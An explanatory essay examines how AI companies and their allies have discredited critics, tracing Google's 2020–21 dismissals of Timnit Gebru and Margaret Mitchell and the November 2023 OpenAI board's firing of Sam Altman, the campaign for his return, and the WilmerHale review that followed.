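# How AI companies and their allies discredit critics, including former board members

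## What it means to discredit a critic, and why AI companies' oversight depends on critics

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are criticized by their own researchers, former board members, and outside academics and campaign groups. These critics complain of biased products, hurried safety work or executives who withhold information from their directors. A company can dispute the criticism, and it can also give the public reasons to ignore the critic. Since 2020, Google, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and several of OpenAI's allies have done both, often in the same statement.

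Discrediting a critic means lowering an audience's trust in that person by attacking their motive, competence, loyalty, funding or conduct, whether or not the attack is true. A company that accurately reveals that a critic is on a competitor's payroll has discredited the critic, and may well have done the public a service. A rebuttal uses evidence or argument to address the critic's claim. Retaliation means penalizing someone for raising a concern, for example by firing them, cutting their pay or suing them.

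A single act can rebut a critic, discredit them, and retaliate against them. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher and announces that the researcher invented the test results behind a public warning. If the announcement is accurate, it rebuts the warning, because the results were the evidence for it, and it also destroys the researcher's credibility. Whether the firing was retaliation depends on whether the company fired the researcher for inventing the results or because of the warning. Outsiders can rarely tell, since the employer holds most of the evidence and may have had more than one reason.

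How much a critic's motive matters depends on the evidence for the claim. When a former director says that the chief executive lied to the board but produces no documents, listeners have only the director's word. They can reasonably ask about grudges, rival investments and poor memory, as a court would with any witness. If the director publishes the emails, the motive hardly matters, because their contents are the same whoever releases them. It still matters a little, since a hostile critic can release the damaging messages and withhold the rest. Most disputes involve some documents, some testimony and an inference that connects them, so an attack on the critic deserves weight roughly in proportion to how much of the claim depends on the critic's word. Psychologists have run experiments on whether audiences actually reason this way.

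Attacks on critics of AI companies have mostly taken these forms, several of which often turn up in one episode:

- Questioning competence: the company or an ally describes the critic as careless, ill-informed or out of their depth.
- Alleging hidden motives or funders: the critic supposedly speaks for a rival, a wealthy donor or an ideological movement.
- Accusing the critic of misconduct, such as leaking, mishandling files or mistreating colleagues.
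- Declaring the matter closed: the company points to an inquiry, often one that it commissioned, and treats further criticism as a refusal to accept the result.
- Using legal process: lawyers threaten to sue, enforce a contract that forbids criticism, or serve a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify).
- Attacking anonymously: unnamed sources or undisclosed sponsors spread the accusation, and nobody has to answer for it.

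Four questions help in judging a response to a critic. The first is whether it addresses the claim. A company can say a great deal about a researcher's temper without mentioning the test that the researcher says it skipped. The second is whether what the company says about the critic is true. The company usually has the records, so an accusation it refuses to document is less credible than one it documents. The third is whether the accusation is relevant to the claim. Someone may have broken the rules on company email and still be right about the company's models. The fourth is whether the response makes speaking out riskier. A lost job or a large legal bill also deters other people from speaking for fear of the consequences, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

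Whether a response to a critic is true and relevant doesn't determine how much harm it does. A true and relevant response can still scare other people out of speaking up, and an entirely false one can leave the critic unharmed.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Anyone can test an AI product once a company has released it, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. They also do not attend the meetings where managers decide how long a safety test should last, or hear what a chief executive tells the directors.

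In 2020, for example, Google added a round of review for its scientists' papers on "sensitive topics", including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Readers could not detect this extra review from the finished papers. The public learned of it that December from journalists who had seen internal web pages and spoken to employees, three of whom said the policy began in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

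Insiders can be wrong. A researcher on one team may not know what another team tested, and a person with a grievance can mistake ordinary confusion for malice. Company secrecy makes an insider's account valuable but also hard to check. The public must take much of it on trust, which is when attacks on the insider's motives do the most damage. If the company refuses to release the relevant documents, the dispute remains about whether to trust the insider.

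### OpenAI's board in 2023

Directors are insiders with a right to information that most employees lack and the power to act on it. At OpenAI in 2023, that power was unusually large. The organisation began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. By 2019, its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit partnership in which investors and employees could earn a capped return. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

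The nonprofit's board controlled the arrangement. The nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz explained in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024) that the nonprofit owned a small company that ran the partnership as its general partner and also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49 percent. Investors in that subsidiary were advised in its operating agreement to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune (2023) observed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not tell OpenAI what to do, even though he had committed billions of dollars.

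The magazine article *Non-profit motives* lists the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three were co-founders of the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The independent members were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of the members could add or remove directors, and no shareholder could overrule the board.

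A charity's directors owe it a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its purposes ahead of their own interests, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Aprill and colleagues stressed that OpenAI's directors owed these duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. A director who thought the chief executive was neglecting those purposes was obliged to investigate, even if the inquiry upset investors.

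Such a board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows. Aprill and colleagues interpret the public reports as showing that the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and then faced a campaign to reinstate him, were concerned that his lack of transparency obstructed their oversight. Directors also ordinarily keep board discussions confidential, an expectation that follows from their duty of loyalty. When a dispute becomes public, they are often supposed to withhold the facts that might justify their decision, while employees, investors and commentators who weren't part of those discussions can speak freely about them.

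In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26 percent stake in the company and still appoints its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Three years before OpenAI's board crisis, Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, a group that studied the social harms of AI. Gebru was known for a 2018 study which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35 percent of the time but made hardly any mistakes with white men. In 2020, she and Mitchell worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others on a paper about large language models, systems that learn to produce text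 from enormous collections of it. Google had a financial stake in the subject because its search engine already used BERT, a language model Google had developed.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, drew on existing research to argue against building ever larger models without considering the consequences. Training them takes a great deal of energy. The paper cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and her collaborators that one training method, in which a computer searches automatically for the best design, produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide; an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The training text is also too vast for anyone to document, and it overrepresents the people who write most online. OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users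 were men.

Bender and colleagues also argued that the race to build larger models drew effort away from research into real language understanding. They warned that readers assume fluent text is meaningful, so a system that only recombines patterns, the "stochastic parrot" of the title, can mislead them. They advised developers to collect no more data than they could document. The argument about misdirected research has held up least well, since larger models became far more capable, but Google's stated objections were not about that argument.

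Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, approved the paper, and she and her co-authors submitted it to a conference. In November 2020 more senior managers told them to retract it or take their names off. Gebru replied with conditions for staying at Google, including that it tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She said that if the company refused, she would agree a leaving date. She then wrote to an internal mailing list about the episode and the slow progress of Google's diversity programmes. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out.

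Jeff Dean, the head of the company's AI research, answered for it in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints his email in full beneath Gebru's own. Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the energy that large models use but left out later work showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

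That criticism was rebuttal, and anyone with the draft could check it. Bender gave a copy to MIT Technology Review. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references, including some to efforts to shrink models and cut their computing costs, which its authors thought insufficient. The reporters also found references to ways of measuring bias, but Dean had complained about ways of reducing it, so his complaint at least partly stands. Bender said she was open to adding references.

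Dean criticized the paper more sharply at a staff meeting in February 2021. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he said it was wrong to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. He probably meant the 284-tonne estimate. Gebru stood by the citation. If Dean was right, the number needed correcting, but that would not have affected the paper's points about undocumented data or about fluent text that misleads readers.

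Dean also complained about timing, writing that Google requires two weeks for internal review and that the authors had allowed one day. The one day seems accurate for the formal step, since Vice dates the submission for review to 7 October and the approval to the day after. An employee group, Google Walkout for Real Change, replied with figures from Google's own system showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, added that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and had never assessed the literature review. The employee group also wrote, in a letter that VentureBeat (2020) quoted, that managers gave the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. Missing citations are a weak reason to order a paper's withdrawal,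 because the normal response is to revise it.

Two of Dean's statements were about Gebru herself. In one, he told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". She had issued an ultimatum, which the company was free to reject. But by her account, she had asked to settle a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her access before she got back. Vice reported that California law treats a worker in that position as fired, and that Bengio knew of no resignation. The wording affected the public argument because it presented her departure as her own decision, whereas a dismissal during a dispute over a paper invites people to ask about the paper.

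Dean also wrote that Gebru had told hundreds of colleagues "to stop work on critical DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] programs". But in her email she urged colleagues to stop writing documents, which she said changed nothing, and to work on holding leaders accountable and finding sources of outside pressure. Dean misrepresented her objection to certain methods as opposition to DEI itself, and the dispute had nothing to do with language models.

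Later reporting made it harder to believe that Google's only concern was quality. Internal reviewers had asked for changes to at least three AI papers to keep them from casting Google's technology in a negative light. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of one of the papers, described the edits in a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, which BusinessLIVE quotes. He wrote that company lawyers had required "considerations" in place of "concerns" and "risks" in place of "dangers", and had removed references to Google's products. Google replied that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That may explain why "breach", which has a legal meaning, was deleted, but not why "concerns" was replaced.

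Google had a partial rebuttal and a defensible reason to reject Gebru's terms, but it had no good explanation for suppressing the paper instead of asking for changes. What Dean told staff about Gebru's email was also misleading. The conference published the paper in March 2021. Mitchell is listed on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether"; she said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her name removed.

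By then Google had dismissed Mitchell too, and her case is harder to judge. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) cites a source who said that, after Gebru's departure, Mitchell used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January, as Fortune (2021) reported, and fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes a company statement that cited several violations of its conduct and security rules, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell wrote that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

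Both accounts may be accurate. An employer has good reason to stop staff from moving colleagues' private data outside the company, whatever their purpose, and a breach on that scale can justify dismissal. But Google's statement did not address the discrimination that Mitchell said she was documenting, and the way she gathered the messages did not change what they said. Google investigated her, reached the verdict and published no evidence for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the breach was serious or just a convenient reason to dismiss her. Alex Hanna, a colleague, accused Google of a "smear campaign" against both women, The Guardian (2021) reported. In Mitchell's case, that claim goes further than the public evidence, because "smear" implies that the accusation against her was false.

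Both women lost their jobs, and others at Google noticed. Bender would not name her remaining Google co-authors to reporters for fear of repercussions, and she predicted a chilling effect on research into AI ethics. Any such effect was far from complete in the first months. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Carlini sent his email two months after her dismissal. The episode also hurt Google, as some academics refused to review its papers for conferences.

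The Ethical AI team had asked in December for an apology and for Gebru's return at a higher level, according to Fortune (2020). Google did not bring her back. On the day it fired Mitchell, the company told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit but declined to say what it had found. It promised to tie the pay of executives at vice president level and above partly to diversity goals, simplify the approval of papers, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and said he was sorry.

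At the staff meeting that week he conceded that the "sensitive topics" review was confusing, and he assigned a senior colleague to clarify it. Google also put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms. Gebru responded that Google now planned to do some of the things she had "presumably got fired asking for", without holding anyone accountable, as quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021). The new procedures support her claim about Google's plans, but the findings that might have shown who was responsible stayed inside the company.

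## October to November 2023: OpenAI's directors and the campaign to reinstate Sam Altman

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had no formal power over the Google executives they criticized, but Helen Toner held one of the six seats on the board that could dismiss Sam Altman. In October 2023, a paper she co-wrote compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival. By the end of November, the board had dismissed Altman, his supporters had forced his return, and Toner had given up her seat.

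In December 2023, newspapers reconstructed the events of those weeks, mostly from people who would not be named. Several participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, brought against Altman and the company. Their testimony carries more weight because a witness who lies under oath can be prosecuted, but they were recalling events from about two years earlier and had forgotten a lot.

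### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions* with colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary, the paper is about how policymakers can tell whether a government or company means what it says about AI. Most of it has nothing to do with OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions* recommends looking for "costly signals", which are statements or actions that the sender would be harmed by abandoning. A public promise to test a model is one example, because breaking it is embarrassing. Two of the three case studies concern governments, and the third concerns companies that release large language models.

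The third caused the trouble. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper described the delay as a costly signal and said Anthropic was avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". This blames ChatGPT's release for haste across the industry, which is a milder criticism than saying that OpenAI skipped its own tests, but it was still unlikely to please readers at OpenAI.

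Altman called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. He worried that officials would take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report. Toner answered that the paper was academic. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, says she offered to write the board an apology and Altman accepted. Bloomberg's source described a milder message, in which she alerted the other directors to the paper and offered to answer questions.

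Altman then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the two of them were not "on the same page on the damage of all this". He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", as quoted in The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023).

So far Altman had done what many chief executives would do. A director's public criticism can hurt a company under investigation, and he was entitled to tell her so. But his reported objections were to a director making the paper's claims about ChatGPT and Claude, and none of them disputed the claims themselves.

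Altman also began talking to other directors about removing Toner, but accounts differ on what he told them. Bloomberg's sources said he told some of them that Tasha McCauley, another independent director, had said "Helen's obviously got to go". When directors asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner off the board, she told them that was "absolutely false", according to the Times. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but did not give Altman's version.

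During the later talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views while he lobbied for the removal, Bloomberg's sources said. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that someone familiar with his side of the story conceded he had been "ham-fisted" but denied he had been manipulative. Both details count against him, though people sometimes apologise just to settle a quarrel, and all these sources are anonymous. Altman probably did give some directors a wrong account of McCauley's view. It is harder to establish whether he did so on purpose. If he did, he was trying to punish a director for a publication by deceiving her colleagues, which would be retaliation and a good reason for a board to lose confidence in him.

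The directors turned down the apology. They thought the problems went deeper, and one person told Bloomberg they feared that an apology for a single incident would make that incident look like the only reason for firing Altman.

### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did more than anyone to persuade the board to act, but he largely agreed with Altman about Toner's paper. In sworn evidence on 1 October 2025, part of which has been posted as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and said he had supported the idea "at least at one point".

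That makes it hard to treat him as a member of Toner's faction. He said he had not dealt with her often in 2023 before they talked about Altman's management. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but had held back because most of the board was friendly to Altman. Departures that year then cut the board from nine members to six.

After Sutskever described his concerns to the three independent directors, one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo. He produced a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He believed the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected that, if Altman learned of the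 board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

He also sent the board a separate memo criticizing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The New Yorker, which investigated Altman in 2026, refers to about seventy pages, which probably combines the 52 pages on Altman with the memo on Brockman. This is an inference, because the deposition excerpts don't give the second memo's length. The magazine's reporters gathered more than 200 pages of documents in all, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos compiled by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

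OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, found weaknesses in the memo. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once led, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it.

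In another passage, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought a new model needed to go through an internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo, he suggested people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. Asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he replied that such knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

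A careful board would have accepted that invitation before voting. Still, Eddy's questions weakened the investigation more than the accusation. Sutskever said he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the safety board episode. Murati, the source of much of the accusation, later testified too. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026) and said he was at times deceptive with her. According to The Mendocino Voice, when Altman was told at the trial that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them, he said he did not agree.

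Sutskever's interests could bias his testimony for or against OpenAI. He now runs a competing AI company, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

One person told Bloomberg that some senior executives had also complained to the board about Altman, and that employees approached directors warily because they feared what would happen if he found out. If this account is right, fear was inhibiting criticism inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and that this showed he was "an effective CEO who is open to different points of view". But executives who feared him would have had the same reason to join a unanimous request.

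### The dismissal and the five days after it

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted during a 15-minute video call to dismiss Altman. They didn't tell Altman or Brockman, because they feared Altman would rally his network against them. OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said in public.

The directors told Altman of his removal around noon on Friday. According to the Times, he asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive. But he later testified that he had warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and that this was "a terrible way to execute it", according to Lopatto (2026) in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. The board said in its statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no example. It also removed Brockman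 as chairman but planned to keep him on staff. He quit, and Fortune (2023) reported the next day that three senior scientists had also resigned.

After the board said Altman was "not consistently candid," people wanted to know what he had concealed. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, asked Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, but she had no answer. He asked D'Angelo whether there had been anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no. That afternoon the directors told about 15 executives on a call that Altman had lied to the board, but said they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons.

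One employee shouted, "This is a coup," and the word spread fast. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what the two men said. The word "coup" captured the secrecy of the dismissal but was wrong, because a majority of the directors could lawfully dismiss the chief executive, and a majority did. Similar language persisted, and six months later Fortune (2024) was still calling Toner one of the "ringleaders" and the four directors "plotters".

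Altman's allies also attributed the firing to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who later took charge of OpenAI's public affairs, framed the firing as a coup by effective altruists. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, made the accusation under his own name, writing that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI (quoted in Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

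On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley telephoned Altman to ask for help in steadying the company. Customers were thinking of leaving, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's staff. More than two dozen supporters gathered at Altman's house in San Francisco and lobbied the directors to reinstate him. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway had already urged him to fight. Murati joined the group and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. When Altman posted that he loved OpenAI's employees, she and dozens of others replied with coloured hearts to show their support publicly.

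Much of this was ordinary lobbying. Altman had lost his job over a charge nobody would explain publicly, and he was free to ask his friends for help. But his supporters did not have to answer the board's complaint, because the board had made so little of it public. Lightcap told staff that the firing was "due to a breakdown in communication", which made an accusation of dishonesty sound like a failure on both sides.

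Altman's side set a deadline of 10 a.m. on Sunday for the board to resign. The directors kept negotiating over who might replace them and whether a law firm should review Altman's conduct. Altman also pushed for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but they refused. That evening they named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had publicly advocated developing AI slowly and safely. About a dozen employees came to hear him, while others posted middle-finger emojis on the company's messaging system.

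Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory, and invited other OpenAI staff to join them. Employees could now threaten to resign without giving up their work, because Microsoft had the computing power for them to continue it. At 4:30 a.m. a frightened employee rang D'Angelo and told him the company would collapse if he did not step down within half an hour. By Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might leave unless the board resigned.

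Sutskever signed the letter. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, although Sutskever himself had written a 52-page memo of such evidence. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X. In 2026 he testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), but he did not say that he had stopped believing his memo.

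The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an independent investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, partly because the departing directors wanted someone there who would remember what had happened.

### The warning about fiduciary duty

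Toner told The Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer tried during those days to make her reverse course. The lawyer, whom she didn't name, said the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (the legal duties of a director) unless she resigned immediately. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic", Robison reported. The account depends on Toner's word, though it resembles what others heard on Friday's call, when Kwon told the directors that they were failing in their legal duties, which could not include letting the company "die".

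The argument had some merit. A charity's directors must protect its assets, and nearly all the value of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets was in the company. If the directors had destroyed that value through carelessness, they might have been liable. But they owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission, and David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing that mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this point was ordinary nonprofit law.

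None of this means that a director must resign because staff threaten to leave. If Toner remembers the lawyer's warning correctly, it went well beyond the law and carried a threat of personal liability while executives were demanding her resignation. "Intimidation" is a fair word for that, even if the lawyer sincerely feared for the company.

### What Toner said about destroying the company

Toner's answer to Kwon became the most damaging sentence of the affair. The Times reported that she said, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

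Sutskever was on the call and confirmed the gist of Toner's remark under oath. The executives had said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". So the remark was genuine, and her critics may have had a softened version of it. She later defended the idea in the Journal, but said the directors had fired Altman to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

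Toner's view had a basis in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is careful about safety, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. It therefore allows for circumstances in which OpenAI ought to give up its own ambitions. Sutskever testified that he would agree with Toner in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

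His distinction is right. Toner was correct that the company's survival was not the board's highest duty. She also had a practical reason to say so, since the executives predicting the company's destruction were among those threatening to leave. If directors must always put survival first, they can never dismiss a chief executive whose staff will leave with him. But it did not follow from the principle that losing OpenAI that weekend would serve humanity, and she gave the executives no argument that it would. To people who feared for their jobs and their work, she sounded indifferent to both.

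The employees then repeated the remark in their letter, writing that the board had told the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They did not mention that Toner was answering the executives' prediction, so the remark looks like a plan. Eddy used almost the same wording when she questioned Sutskever two years later, though she then asked him for the context.

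The remark was relevant to whether Toner had good judgment in a crisis. It had no bearing on whether Altman had misled the board.

### How far the directors earned the criticism

The case against the directors' competence is strong. They made a grave accusation and withheld the evidence, and an unexplained accusation deserves scepticism whoever makes it. Some of their reasons for silence were respectable. They had legal advice to say little, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that they felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Murati. That left them depending on her. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was not interested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize that "she was the wind".

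They were also badly prepared. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", although he had worked with them for years. The directors had apparently not planned for the reaction of Microsoft, which supplied money and computers that OpenAI relied on.

The talks with Anthropic gave the directors' opponents stronger grounds for criticism than anything in Toner's paper. Sutskever testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy about it", but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The proposal was dropped almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

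Toner disputed Sutskever's account when the transcript came out, but her own sworn evidence confirms part of it. Lopatto (2026) reported her evidence that the board discussed both a merger with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that she thought it "an option worth considering". The remaining disagreement is about her role. Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had said she suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

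A reasonable employee could be appalled that Toner, a month after praising Anthropic in print, was willing to consider handing it OpenAI. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and fellow executive at Anthropic. These ties are fair grounds for asking whether Toner could judge a merger impartially, but they are poor evidence of a plot. By every account, the merger came up after the firing, when the board was looking for anyone who could run a company whose staff were in revolt, and Sutskever had spent a year wanting Altman gone without wanting Anthropic involved with OpenAI.

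The employees' opposition was also real, since no publicity campaign could have persuaded more than nine in ten of them to sign the letter from nothing. But they signed for different reasons. Sutskever wanted to save the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI policy there, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The letter shows how badly the directors had lost the staff's support, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman had been honest with the board, which most of the signatories were in no position to know.

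Effective altruism explains little of what happened. Toner belonged to that community, and the directors shared a concern about AI that might surpass human intelligence. The Times also reported that some of them thought ChatGPT's success was at odds with building AI safely, so safety concerns were part of the context. But Toner said at the time that they had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work, and under oath she cited Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight as the reasons for removing him. Sutskever's memo largely complains that Altman lied to executives and played them off against each other. Even a board with no interest in AI safety would have had to take those complaints seriously.

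In *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued after the deposition that Altman's side had scapegoated effective altruists to hide Altman's conduct. He also thought the board had handled the firing badly, and he quoted a defence of Altman by Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who believed that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz is right about the effect of the effective altruist label. It is less certain that the people who used it meant to hide anything, since Khosla may have believed what he wrote. Because the board stayed silent, a theory about the directors' beliefs was easier to find than the facts about Altman's conduct.

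"Smear" therefore describes only some of what was said about the directors. They were ill-prepared, and they explained themselves so poorly that their own interim chief executive could not defend them. But the claims that they had staged a coup or acted for an ideological movement were false or nearly so, and they gave people a reason not to ask what was in the memo. In early December, Conway was still pressing Altman to do something about the talk of why he had been fired, texting him that it was "not true!!!" Altman replied that the new board "really want silence".

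## December 2023 to May 2024: the WilmerHale review and the reply to the former directors

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. Two new directors organized it, Bret Taylor, a software executive who became OpenAI's chairman, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard. The third member of the new board, Adam D'Angelo, had voted for the dismissal and did not sit on their committee. On 8 December OpenAI announced that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. When the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley criticized Altman in public the following May, the new board cited this review as a reason to treat their complaints as settled.

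Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that Altman had helped install Taylor and Summers. The two men wrote in The Economist that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both statements are probably true, since Altman's side and the old board had negotiated over who would fill the seats. Neither man had voted on the dismissal, which made them well suited to judge it. But Taylor had told staff that the board would "further stabilize the OpenAI organization", and he listed the review as part of that work. He was right to want stability after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, but that goal also gave the people overseeing the review a reason to prefer findings that upset nobody.

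### What OpenAI published in March 2024

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review. The firm had gone through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. On the same day OpenAI put Altman back on the board, named three more directors and promised governance reforms, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

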